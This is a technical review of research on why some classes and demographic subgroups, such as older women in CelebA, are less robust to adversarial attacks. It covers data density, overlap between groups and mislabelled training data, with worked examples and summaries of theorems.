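Naseer and colleagues defined density but reported no density for any class, before or after applying their method. They used each class's failure rate to decide how many examples to add. This makes the argument circular, since a fragile class counts as underrepresented because it is fragile.

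According to the survey by Xiong and colleagues, the leukemia and iris experiments show that unequal density predicts robustness bias better than unequal counts do. The survey also explains that the method treats early failure under perturbation as a sign of low density. However, the experiments support only the narrower conclusion that equal counts do not guarantee equal robustness.

The density of each iris species can be roughly estimated by dividing its number of flowers by the volume of a box that runs from its lowest to its highest value on each of the four measurements. The full dataset has 50 flowers per species, which gives about 35 flowers per unit of volume for setosa, 10 for versicolor and 4 for virginica. By this estimate, setosa is about nine times as dense as virginica, even though their counts are equal.

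Setosa is the species farthest from the other two, which overlap with each other, so we would also expect it to be the most robust because of its separation. Even if it is the most robust, that would not prove that density was the reason.

### Whether equal density would help

The earlier example with two bell curves shows the effect equal density can have in a simple case. The wide class has twice the spread of the narrow one, so in one dimension it needs twice as many examples for equal density. The attacker has a budget of 1 in every row, and adversarial training uses the same budget.

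| Training | Examples, narrow to wide | Error under attack, narrow | Error under attack, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 to 1 | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Ordinary | 1 to 2 | 36.9% | 20.2% |
| Adversarial | 1 to 1 | 10.8% | 35.2% |
| Adversarial | 1 to 2 | 25.2% | 25.2% |

Equal density removes the gap under adversarial training, as doubling the wide class's weight did earlier, but creates a gap of 17 percentage points under ordinary training, which Naseer and colleagues used. Both classes then have 9.1% error before an attack, but an attack of the same fixed size causes more errors in the tightly packed class, as in the first example of two equally accurate groups.

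The number of examples needed for equal density also grows quickly with the number of features. If the wide class has twice the spread on each of five features, it occupies 32 times the volume and needs 32 times as many examples. If the classes keep the same positions and spreads along the line between their centers, a linear classifier trained on such data would make the fewest errors by assigning every input to the wide class. A neural network might avoid this because it can draw a curved boundary around the narrow class.

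### A bound from peak density

There is a stronger theoretical case for density in Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* They treated each image as a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1, and each class as a probability distribution over that cube. U_c is the highest density that class c reaches anywhere. If a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to class c, then the share of the class that it either misclassifies or leaves open to an L2 attack of size ε is at least

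1 − U_c × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

The proof starts from the region that the classifier assigns to other classes, which fills at least half of the cube. Widening this region by ε in every direction covers nearly the whole cube, whatever the region's shape. An input of class c is safe only in the small volume that remains. The density of the class is at most U_c, so the share of its inputs that are safe is at most U_c times that volume.

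A class spread evenly over the cube has U_c = 1, the lowest possible value. At a budget of 1, at least 99.97% of such a class is vulnerable. If U_c is 1,000, the guaranteed minimum falls to 70%, and if U_c is above about 3,400, the bound gives no guarantee.

Image classes probably far exceed that value. A class that evenly fills a box half as wide as the cube has a U_c of 4,096 in 12 dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. In that many dimensions, the bound would not constrain such a class until the L2 budget reached about 18, roughly ten times the L2 distance that the usual L-infinity budget allows.

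High density therefore removes one obstacle to robustness but does not guarantee it. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), this family of bounds no longer shows that adversarial examples are inevitable if most of a class lies in small regions, but a robust classifier also requires those regions to be far enough from other classes.

Shafahi and colleagues supported their theory by comparing MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. They enlarged the digits by turning each pixel into a block of four, which gave the two datasets almost the same number of dimensions. The CIFAR-10 classifier was still much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Neighboring pixels are more strongly correlated in the digits, so they inferred that the digit classes are more concentrated. However, they did not calculate U_c for either dataset,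 and digits and photographs also differ in how well their classes are separated. The comparison was between datasets, so it does not show that denser classes within a dataset are more robust.

U_c also describes the population from which the examples come, so collecting more examples does not change it. *UnbiasedNets* instead defines density by counting training examples, so copying every example in a class would double it. Random oversampling copied AML patients and left the bias almost unchanged, at 0.221 compared with 0.223. If density matters, it is probably because new examples cover parts of the input space that the old ones missed.

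### Attacks that start far from the training data

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) provide some of the most direct evidence on coverage in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*. For each test image, they calculated the average distance to its five nearest training images, using the features a neural network had learned. They then attacked adversarially trained models on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. On all three datasets, attacks tended to succeed more often on images farther from the training data, even though the researchers attacked only images the model had classified correctly.

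The researchers also estimated how much the training and test images differed within each class. They published only the average over all classes, so their results do not show whether classes with larger differences were less robust. Fashion-MNIST had the smallest average difference and the lowest attack success rate, at 6.4%, while CIFAR-10 had the largest difference and a rate of 37.9%. This is only weak evidence that larger differences reduce robustness, because the attack budget varied between datasets.

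The blind-spot attack begins with a valid image that the training data do not cover well. Zhang and colleagues made such images by slightly changing the contrast or brightness of test images, then searched for adversarial examples near them. Reducing the contrast of MNIST digits to 80% left accuracy at 98.4%, but attacks succeeded on 52.3% of the digits, up from 9.7%. The researchers also reduced the attacker's budget by the same proportion, so the fainter digits do not explain the increase.

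Their own distance measure, however, could not reliably detect the altered images, because it placed them almost as close to the training data as the originals. Either the measure missed a real lack of coverage, or the model depended on exact brightness for some other reason. The experiment shows that adversarial training protected a narrow range of images, but not that low density was the cause.

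According to Xiong and colleagues, other researchers found that adversarial examples from sparse regions are more likely to fool several models trained on the same data. One defense uses a generative model to detect inputs from sparse regions and moves them toward denser ones before classifying them. This work does not compare whole classes or demographic groups.

### Packing the learned features more tightly

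A model can also change density without any change to the data. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, defined the sample density near a point z as

density(z) = number of training examples near z / volume of that neighborhood

They measured this in feature space, where a network represents each image as a list of learned features. They argued that the usual loss lets these representations scatter because it rewards only the correct class's lead over the others. Their alternative loss gives each class a fixed center and penalizes an image's squared distance from it. The centers are as far apart as possible, so the loss promotes separation between classes as well as density.

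The experiments also tested randomly placed centers to distinguish the effect of the new loss from that of well-separated centers. On CIFAR-10, under a 50-step attack with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 3.6% for an ordinary network, 18.4% for the new loss with random centers, and 24.8% for the new loss with well-separated ones. Most of the apparent gain therefore didn't require the best possible separation, though random centers still keep the classes apart to some extent. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%.

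These figures probably overstate the gain. Florian Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented the defense with attacks designed for it. In the original study, accuracy under a separate attack that does not use gradients fell from 57% to 37% when the attack was given more computation. Pang and colleagues also added the new loss to adversarial training, where the benefit was smaller. Under the same 50-step attack, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5% in one version and from 53.9% to 55.0% in another. They reported averages over all classes, so it is unclear whether the weakest classes gained the most.

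### Why density is hard to measure

A convincing test would take classes of equal size, change the density of one and measure robust accuracy for each. No such experiment appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. It would be hard to design, because a class's average density is its count divided by its volume. With the count fixed, changing the density means changing how widely the examples are spread, which may also move them closer to another class.

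Measuring density is a further problem. A common estimate, which *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) uses to help find inputs that a model misclassifies, looks at the distance from a point x to its k-th nearest neighbor. With n examples in d dimensions, the estimated density is

f(x) = k / (n × c × r^d)

where r is that distance and c is a constant that depends on d. In two dimensions, a 10% error in r changes the estimate by about 20%. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the same error changes it by a factor of about 10 to the power of 127.

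There are also too few examples to fill the space. Splitting each of the five leukemia features into a low half and a high half creates 32 cells, about one for each of the 38 training patients. Splitting each feature the same way with 3,072 features would leave almost every cell empty, however many photographs one collected. Real images also occupy only a thin part of the space. Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that U_c is infinite if that part has no volume.

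Researchers therefore often measure density or distance in a network's feature space, which has fewer dimensions and reflects similarity better than raw pixels do. The features Zhang and colleagues used still had hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and standard density estimates worked poorly, so they used the average distance to the nearest neighbors instead.

Using learned features also makes the result depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues estimated the difference between CIFAR-10's training and test images to be 0.571 with features from an adversarially trained network, but 0.143 with features from an ordinary one.

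## Older women in CelebA: small groups whose features overlap with larger ones

A group's density depends only on its own examples, but the training examples most similar to a particular face may belong to another group, especially if the person's own group is small. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024) investigated this problem in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups* by attacking models trained on photographs of celebrities. They divided the photographs into intersectional subgroups, here combinations of age and sex.

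CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, and each photograph has 40 yes-or-no labels, according to MMLab's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*. The labels "young" and "male" divide the photographs into four subgroups. According to counts in *SwordBench* (2026), younger women make up about 51% of the training portion, younger men 27%, older men 15% and older women 7%. The labels record how someone else perceived each face, and *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) found little documentation of who the annotators were or how they resolved unclear cases.

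### Attacking a model that has no classes

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learn to copy images. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Engineers use autoencoders to compress images, remove noise and generate new pictures.

A variational autoencoder turns each image into a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single one. During training, the decoder receives a random code from the cloud and has to rebuild the image from it. Training minimizes

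reconstruction error + β × (difference between the cloud and a standard bell curve)

An ordinary VAE has β = 1. A higher β draws all the clouds towards the same bell curve, which encourages each number in the code to represent a separate feature of the image. In *Improving VAEs Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2021) found that methods for separating features in this way also made the models more robust. But if β is too high, the codes retain too little information about the images.

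An autoencoder doesn't choose between classes, so it has no robust accuracy. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues instead used the maximum damage attack, which they took from Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*. Within an L-infinity budget, the attack searches for the change to an image that moves its code as far as possible. The researchers then measured the harm as

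adversarial deviation = L2 distance between the reconstructions of the original and attacked images

A larger deviation means less robustness. Autoencoders resist attacks better than classifiers do, so the researchers allowed changes large enough for a person to see.

They trained three models, with β set to 1, 5 and 10, and attacked 60 randomly chosen images from each subgroup. They took all the images from the training data, where they expected the models to be most robust, so the results don't show how robust the models are on new faces.

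### Smaller groups and larger groups

Older people, the smaller age group, had a higher median deviation than younger people. Women also had a higher median deviation than men, even though there were more women. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues concluded that group size affects robustness but does not determine it alone.

The comparison between women and men is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The study took equal samples from the four subgroups, so half of the women it attacked were presumably older. In the training data, only about 12% of the women are older, compared with 37% of the men. Suppose the average deviation is 0.10 for both younger subgroups, 0.15 for older men and 0.20 for older women. With equal samples, women average 0.150 and men 0.125. With the subgroups' actual shares, women average 0.112 and men 0.118, which makes men less robust. In this example, no smaller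 subgroup is more robust than a larger one, so subgroup size alone could explain the result for women.

Older women, the smallest of the four subgroups, had the largest deviations at β = 1, followed by older men. Raising β to 5 reduced every subgroup's deviations, but older women remained the least robust. At β = 10, the deviations were about as large as at β = 1, and those of older women varied much more.

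A model's reconstruction error on a face before an attack did not predict how well the model would resist the attack. Some younger faces with errors of 0.05 to 0.06 had deviations below 0.125, while some older faces with errors of 0.02 to 0.03 had deviations above 0.2.

### How an older woman's face becomes a younger one

At β = 5, some reconstructions of attacked images of older people resembled members of a larger subgroup. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues compared the codes of a few of these images with the nearest codes from each subgroup. The attack had moved the older women's codes among those of younger women, and the older men's codes among those of younger men or younger women. Before the attack, nearby younger faces had not visibly affected the reconstructions.

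Where the clouds of codes for several images overlap, the decoder can receive the same code from any of them. If training penalizes squared error, the decoder's best output is an average of those images, weighted by how likely each is to produce that code. Where most of the nearby images show younger women, this average will look like a younger woman.

A simplified case shows how group size and overlap interact. Suppose the codes of older and younger women follow two bell curves along a line, each with standard deviation 1. An older woman's code starts at the center of her group, and an attack moves it half a standard deviation towards the younger women. The table gives the share of older women among all women at her code, first for groups of equal size and then for CelebA's ratio of about 7.6 younger women to each older one.

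| Distance between centers | Younger women per older woman | Older share before attack | Older share after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 49% | 26% |
| 4 | 1 | above 99% | above 99% |
| 4 | 7.6 | above 99% | 98% |

The ratio of younger to older women matters a lot when the two groups' features overlap and hardly at all when they are far apart. If they overlap, equal numbers would help older women, but the attack would still move their features towards a neighborhood with more younger women.

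Experiments with classes of equal size offer some evidence that similarity between classes matters separately from their size. Lee and colleagues trained networks to distinguish birds from a second class, which was deer, horses or trucks. The farther the second class was from birds in a robust model's features, the more accurate the network was on birds and the smaller the gap between the two classes. They also distinguished between models favoring common classes, as happens with long-tailed data, and attacks pushing images towards similar classes. These two effects cannot be separated for older women in CelebA, because younger women are the largest subgroup and also share their sex.

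Privacy tools that disguise faces from recognition networks protect minority faces less well. In *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems*, Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues (2023) traced this to the networks' features, in which faces cluster by demographic group. In that setting, separation from other groups appears to make a face harder to disguise, whereas older women in CelebA are vulnerable partly because their features overlap with those of larger groups.

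Low data density could also explain the damage. In *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, Khan and Storkey (2023) describe how a small change can move a code into a region with few or no training examples, where nothing constrains the decoder's output. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found the most heavily damaged faces both in mixed neighborhoods, which suggests overlap, and at the edges of the data, which suggests low density.

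β may affect the two problems differently. A higher β draws all the codes towards one bell curve, which should leave fewer empty regions but could also bring the subgroups closer together. That would explain why β = 5 helped every subgroup without removing older women's disadvantage, although the study did not measure how much the subgroups overlapped at each setting.

### What classifiers made of the reconstructions

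To measure how often faces switched subgroups, the researchers trained one classifier to predict age and another to predict sex. They applied both to the original photographs, their reconstructions and the reconstructions of the attacked images. The table shows the drop in each classifier's accuracy, in percentage points, from the original photographs to the reconstructions of the attacked images.

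| Subgroup | Age, β = 1 | Age, β = 5 | Age, β = 10 | Sex, β = 1 | Sex, β = 5 | Sex, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger women | 28 | 2 | 2 | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| Younger men | 28 | 5 | 10 | 32 | 13 | 8 |
| Older men | 20 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| Older women | 27 | 22 | 20 | 32 | 12 | 13 |

At β = 1, older women lost slightly less accuracy in age prediction than either younger subgroup, and they lost the same 32 points in sex prediction as younger men. At the higher settings, age prediction recovered for most people but not for older women, whose accuracy fell from 98% to 77% at β = 5 and to 78% at β = 10. Accuracy on younger women's ages barely changed. One would expect this asymmetry if attacks moved older women towards younger women but rarely the reverse.

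The classifier got the age right for 59 of the 60 original photographs of older women, 54 of their reconstructions at β = 5, and 46 of the attacked reconstructions. Reconstruction therefore accounted for five of the 13 lost correct predictions, and the attack for the other eight.

The sex predictions fit the proposed mechanism less well. An older woman whose face takes on the features of younger women should still look like a woman. But at β = 5, the classifier mistook 13 older women for men, up from six.

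The result for older men is even harder to explain as a pull towards the largest subgroup. At the same setting, the classifiers got the sex wrong for 11 attacked older men but the age wrong for only two. If both classifiers received the same 60 images, they labeled at least nine of these men as older women, the smallest subgroup in the data.

At β = 10, adversarial deviation was about as high as at β = 1, but the classifiers performed almost as well as at β = 5, or better. Averaged over the four subgroups, they correctly predicted 82% of ages and 86% of sexes from attacked reconstructions at β = 10, compared with 83% and 84% at β = 5, and 65% and 68% at β = 1. Adversarial deviation counts a change to the background as much as an equally large change to the face, so it is an imperfect measure of how recognizable a person remains.

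### What 60 images per group can support

With 60 images per subgroup, each face counts for 1.7 percentage points. The 77% accuracy in predicting older women's ages has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 86%. Still, the number of correct age predictions at β = 5 fell by 13 for older women and by three for the next-worst subgroup, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The losses of 12, 13 and 17 points in sex prediction at that setting correspond to seven, eight and 10 faces, so their order means little. The researchers trained only one model at each value of β, and retraining might change the results.

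A stronger attack might also change the measured gap between subgroups. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, found that existing attacks on autoencoders often miss the most damaging change because some layers almost erase the gradient, which the attack uses to choose its direction. Some of the weaker attacks they tested are, like the attack on CelebA, designed to move the code as far as possible. If such attacks come closer to the worst case for some subgroups than for others, the measured gap will be wrong.

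The 2024 study observed groups of different sizes but never changed the size of any group, so it did not test its plausible conclusion that adding data does not always remove disparities. A direct test would train a model on equal numbers of images from all four subgroups. CelebA's training portion has enough images of older women for this, about 11,000, but they may show only around 550 different women because the dataset has about 20 photographs per person.

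### Other intersectional subgroups

*FIDA* (2026), which attacks face models by planting hidden triggers, compares racial groups but leaves combinations of race, age and sex to future work. Audits without attacks do examine combinations of attributes. One of these, *CIFA* (2026), found that one model was 7.5 points less accurate on its worst CelebA subgroup than overall.

Small samples make such comparisons difficult. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) divided a face dataset designed to be balanced into 126 combinations of race, age and sex. The largest group, white women in their twenties, had 2,972 images, while Middle Eastern women over 70 had 22.

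Chest X-rays also provide evidence that similar subgroups share the effects of an attack, though here the attacker poisoned the training data. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) changed the labels of pneumonia patients in one subgroup to "no finding". They scored each subgroup by how quickly its missed diagnoses rose, relative to those of all patients, as they changed more labels. When they attacked male patients aged 20 or under, those patients scored 3.16 and female patients of the same age scored 2.45. When they attacked the female patients instead, the female patients scored only −0.18, while the male patients scored 1.99.

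Whether smaller groups were more vulnerable depended on how Kulkarni and colleagues defined vulnerability. By two definitions, smaller groups tended to be more vulnerable, with correlations of −0.87 and −0.89 between size and vulnerability. By the definition used for the scores above, the correlation was 0.34, which could easily be due to chance. They preferred this definition because it also identified other groups that an attack harmed.

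## Mislabelled training data and the groups that contain more of it

Training labels are often wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) reports several wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. One group can have a higher rate of wrong labels than another, for example if annotators misjudge its members more often. Most of the evidence on how wrong labels affect robustness comes from output classes or whole datasets, so applying it to demographic groups requires some theory.

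### How one wrong label exposes its neighbors

A network that fits a wrong label also gives wrong answers in a small region around that example, because its output changes gradually as the image changes. If a training photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", an attacker can alter similar photographs of cats slightly so that they fall within this region. The attacker doesn't need to know which labels are wrong, because searching for changes that increase the network's error tends to lead to such regions.

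Ordinary accuracy barely changes, because few new photographs fall inside these regions. Researchers call it benign overfitting when a model fits the errors in its training data and still classifies new inputs well.

Sanyal and colleagues demonstrated the effect with two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to the pixels, flipped some of the labels, and trained a network until it fit all of them. At one level of pixel noise, the network made almost no errors on new examples over a range of flip rates, but many more under attack. When the pixel noise was very low, the examples of each digit were too similar for the network to fit the wrong labels, and it remained robust.

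In the network's learned features, most adversarial examples lay close to training examples with wrong labels. After 20 training steps, the network had learned a good boundary but had not yet fit the wrong labels, and there were far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 steps, when it had fit all the labels, including the wrong ones.

### The number of examples that guarantees vulnerability

Sanyal and colleagues proved that under certain conditions, any classifier that fits all its training labels must be vulnerable, whatever its design. The theorem is for two classes and describes the data as a set of k balls, each of radius ρ. It has four conditions:

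- Together, the balls contain at least a share c₁ of the data.
- Each ball contains at least a share c₂/k, where c₂ is no larger than c₁.
- All the inputs in a ball have the same correct label.
- Each training label is flipped with probability η, independently of the others.

If the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ k / (η × c₂) × log(k / δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can cause errors on at least a share c₁ of all inputs.

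In the proof, a randomly drawn training example lands in a given ball and receives a wrong label with probability at least η × c₂/k. The chance that none of m examples does so is therefore at most exp(−η × c₂ × m/k). Summed over all k balls, this chance is at most δ when m is as large as the formula requires, so every ball contains a mislabeled example with probability at least 1 − δ. Two points in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker can then move any input in the ball onto the mislabeled example, where the model gives the wrong answer.

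### Two groups that differ only in their noise rates

The theorem applies to each group separately, using that group's own examples and noise rate. Suppose two groups each fill 100 balls, and every ball contains 0.9% of its group. The only difference is that 2% of labels are wrong in one group and 10% in the other. Then k = 100, c₁ = c₂ = 0.9, and δ = 0.05 for 95% confidence.

The theorem guarantees that 90% of the group with 2% noise is vulnerable once the group has about 42,200 examples. For the group with 10% noise, about 8,450 examples are enough. Both thresholds correspond to about 845 wrong labels, because the noise rate and the number of examples enter the formula only as a product.

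With smaller samples, an attacker can also make the model misclassify part of each group. The table gives the expected minimum share, calculated from the chance that a ball contains at least one wrong label.

| Examples in the group | 2% wrong labels | 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.8% | 53.4% |
| 5,000 | 53.4% | 89.0% |
| 10,000 | 75.1% | 90.0% |
| 50,000 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

These figures are lower bounds, so the true gap between the groups could be larger or smaller than the one in the table. Wrong labels in one group could also make members of another more vulnerable to adversarial attack if the two groups' features overlap, as those of older and younger women do in CelebA.

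The table implies that rebalancing can raise the guaranteed minimum for the group that gains examples. Suppose the group with 2% noise has 5,000 examples and the group with 10% noise has 1,000. Each then has about 100 wrong labels and the same guaranteed minimum of 53.4%. Collecting another 4,000 examples of the noisier group at the same noise rate makes the groups equal in size but raises that group's minimum to 89.0%.

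Copying the existing 1,000 examples would not have this effect, because it leaves the wrong labels in place. SMOTE could make the problem worse by giving wrong labels to some of the new examples it creates. Checking and correcting the labels of the 1,000 examples would help more than either, since the guarantee no longer applies once no wrong labels remain.

### When more data makes a model less robust

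The problem arises only if the model fits the wrong labels. A model that averages over neighboring examples should benefit from more data, because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, found this contrast in models that predict a number instead of a class. Here, label noise means random errors in the training values. They increased the training set from 80 to 300 examples and let an attacker change the single input feature by up to 0.1, on a scale from −2 to 2. The average squared error under attack fell from 0.191 to 0.121 for a method that smooths over the noise, but rose from 1.233 to 2.246 for a method that fits every training value exactly, an effect they call the curse of sample size.

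They also proved that it affects every method that fits noisy values closely. For small attacks, fitting the noise adds an error proportional to n × r^d, where n is the number of training examples, r is the attacker's budget and d is the number of features. This product is roughly the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. Any of these examples could have a badly wrong value, so collecting more data gives the attacker more chances to find one.

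Training for longer has a similar effect. Peng and Yang trained a network to predict cars' fuel economy from their weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, its ordinary error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. The error under attack grew by a smaller proportion when the network used all the available features, which fits their theory because the same number of examples is more spread out when there are more features.

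Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, found a related result for linear models with more parameters than training examples. As the training set grows, ordinary error can fall to zero while error under attack grows without limit. Noise in the training values causes this, since a model that fits noise-free values exactly remains robust.

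However, fitting wrong labels does not always ruin robustness. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that an adversarially trained linear classifier can fit noisy labels and still be almost as robust as possible against moderate attacks. This is compatible with the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues, which applies only when there are enough examples, close enough together, to put a wrong label near most inputs.

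### A law for any distribution

Real images may not form dense balls that each contain a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed both requirements. They take any bounded region that contains a share μ of the data and count the balls needed to cover it, using balls as wide as the attacker's budget. If that number is N and

m ≥ 8N / (μ × η) × log(2N / δ)

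then at least a quarter of μ is vulnerable in any classifier that fits all the labels, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the example with 100 balls, the broader law guarantees only 22.5% vulnerability instead of 90%, and even that requires about 369,000 examples at 2% noise or 73,700 at 10%. The number of balls also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal estimated that covering the whole space of MNIST images could require about 10^784 training images, but the effect already appears in networks trained on 50,000.

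Paleka and Sanyal showed that no law that holds for arbitrary data and classifiers can be much stronger. If the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the examples are so far apart that some classifier can fit an exponentially large number of noisy labels and remain almost completely robust. The extra vulnerability of real networks must therefore come from properties of the images or from how networks fit wrong labels. They suggested that a network creates a larger region of wrong answers than it needs to, especially in directions where real images do not vary. An attacker can then reach a wrong answer by leaving the usual range of images, even if the nearest mislabeled photograph is far away.

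### Why the noise rate is a poor predictor

The theorems assume that label errors are spread at random. Paleka and Sanyal proved that random errors are nearly as harmful as the worst possible arrangement. With twice the attack budget and a somewhat larger training set, they cause at least half the vulnerability that an adversary could cause by choosing where to put the errors.

Other arrangements are much less harmful. In the paper's example, half the data lie in a few common clusters and the other half are scattered over many rare ones. A wrong label exposes many inputs if it falls in a common cluster but very few if it falls in a rare one.

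Suppose there are 100 common clusters and 10,000 rare ones, and a group has 5,000 training examples. An attacker can move an input anywhere within its cluster but not into another. The table compares three ways the group's labels could be wrong.

| Wrong labels in the group | Where they fall | Inputs exposed by wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Evenly across all data | 47% |
| 2% | Evenly across all data | 20% |
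| 10% | Only in rare clusters | 2.4% |

The first two figures are minimums for any model that fits all the labels. A model can achieve the third if it gives wrong answers only where fitting the labels requires it. A group with 10% noise could therefore be much more robust than an otherwise identical group with 2%, depending on which members are mislabelled.

Human errors seem closer to the less harmful case. Paleka and Sanyal used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which a majority vote of three people decided each image's label. About 9% of the labels were wrong on CIFAR-10 and about 40% on CIFAR-100. They trained some networks until the networks fit these labels, and trained others on the original labels or on labels with random errors at the same rates. On both datasets, attacks succeeded less often against the networks trained on human errors than against those trained on random errors.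 On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on human errors were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels.

To find out why, they used a memorization score, which measures how much more likely a network is to give an image its training label if the image was in the training data than if it was left out. A high score suggests the image is unusual, since the network couldn't infer its label from other images. The CIFAR-10 images that people mislabeled had higher scores than average, which suggests people make mistakes mostly on unusual images.

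Another possible reason is that human errors may lie near boundaries where margins are already small, since people are more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a truck. The experiment did not separate these explanations, and it measured robustness over all classes together, so it doesn't show whether the classes with more human errors were less robust. Errors against a demographic group could also be more harmful than these. For example, if annotators apply a stereotype to the group's typical members, the wrong labels will fall where its data are densest.

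### Rare examples that resemble mistakes

Adversarial training should discourage a model from fitting wrong labels, because every small region of wrong answers increases the error under attack. Sanyal and colleagues tested this by giving random labels to 15% of MNIST's training images, or about 9,000. An ordinary network fit them all. An adversarially trained network got 997 training images wrong, 994 of which had random labels, but it still fit most of the random labels.

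Adversarial training also fails to fit some correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, training accuracy fell from 99.98% with ordinary training to 86.03% with adversarial training at an L2 budget of 1.0, and test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 81.62%. The training images that adversarially trained networks misclassified tended to be unusual, and Sanyal and colleagues found test images closely resembling them that the networks also misclassified.

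A synthetic example shows how this could affect a small subgroup. Its two classes lie in circles of different sizes, and the smaller circles contain fewer data points. Ordinary training classified every circle correctly but left very small margins around many of them. Adversarial training widened the margins around the large circles but misclassified some of the small ones entirely. Adversarial training can treat a few correctly labeled members of a rare subgroup the same way it treats mislabeled members of a common one.

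Fitting rare training examples does little to make networks robust on similar test images either. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, classed about 40% of CIFAR-100's training images as atypical because networks could fit them only by memorizing their labels. With long enough adversarial training, networks fit nearly all of these images, even under attack. On similar test images, accuracy without an attack gradually rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10%. Each atypical image has only a few others like it in the training data, which may be too few for robustness even when they are enough for accuracy.

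Training on atypical images also made typical ones easier to attack. A ResNet18 trained without atypical images correctly classified 92% of typical test images without an attack and 52% under attack. Including all the atypical images lowered these rates to 85% and 44%. Xu and colleagues attributed the drop to atypical images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. CIFAR-100 has few wrong labels, so correctly labelled but unusual images can evidently do the same kind of harm as mislabelled ones.

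This creates a trade-off between common and rare subgroups. Leaving out the rare examples makes the majority more robust and raises the average, while keeping them gives the rare subgroup some accuracy but little robustness. In the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize existing methods for treating valid but unusual examples as noise. They warn that suppressing both can remove the examples a model needs to be fair.

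### Training less firmly on hard examples

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10's training images by difficulty, measured by how often a network misclassified them during training. Removing the hardest 10,000 raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the easiest 10,000 lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%.

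Hard images contributed little to robustness. A network adversarially trained on only the 10,000 hardest images had 8.7% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing among ten classes, compared with 39.6% for the 10,000 easiest. Giving random labels to the hardest 5,000 images barely changed robust accuracy, from 46.1% to 45.7%, although clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Random labels on the easiest 5,000 images steadily reduced robust accuracy as training continued. This is further evidence that it matters which images are mislabelled, as well as how many.

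Training normally pushes the network towards 100% confidence in the given label. The new method, difficulty proportional label smoothing, keeps the hard images but lowers this target for harder images and divides the remainder among the other classes. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the target was 50% for the hardest image and close to 100% for the easiest. Training then pushes the network less strongly to create a small separate region for an image that does not fit its surroundings.

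The researchers divided CIFAR-10 into five easy classes (airplane, automobile, horse, ship and truck) and five hard ones (bird, cat, deer, dog and frog). The table shows robust accuracy under a strong attack with a budget of 8/255. The easy-class figures for TRADES are calculated from the overall averages.

| Training | Easy classes, before | Easy classes, after | Hard classes, before | Hard classes, after |
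|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 67.6% | 68.7% | 36.0% | 39.4% |
| TRADES | 68.6% | 70.2% | 39.5% | 40.2% |

Both sets of classes became more robust under both kinds of training. The gap between them narrowed from 31.6 to 29.2 points with basic adversarial training but widened from 29.1 to 30.1 with TRADES. These results are therefore stronger evidence that hard examples reduce robustness than that they cause the gap between classes.

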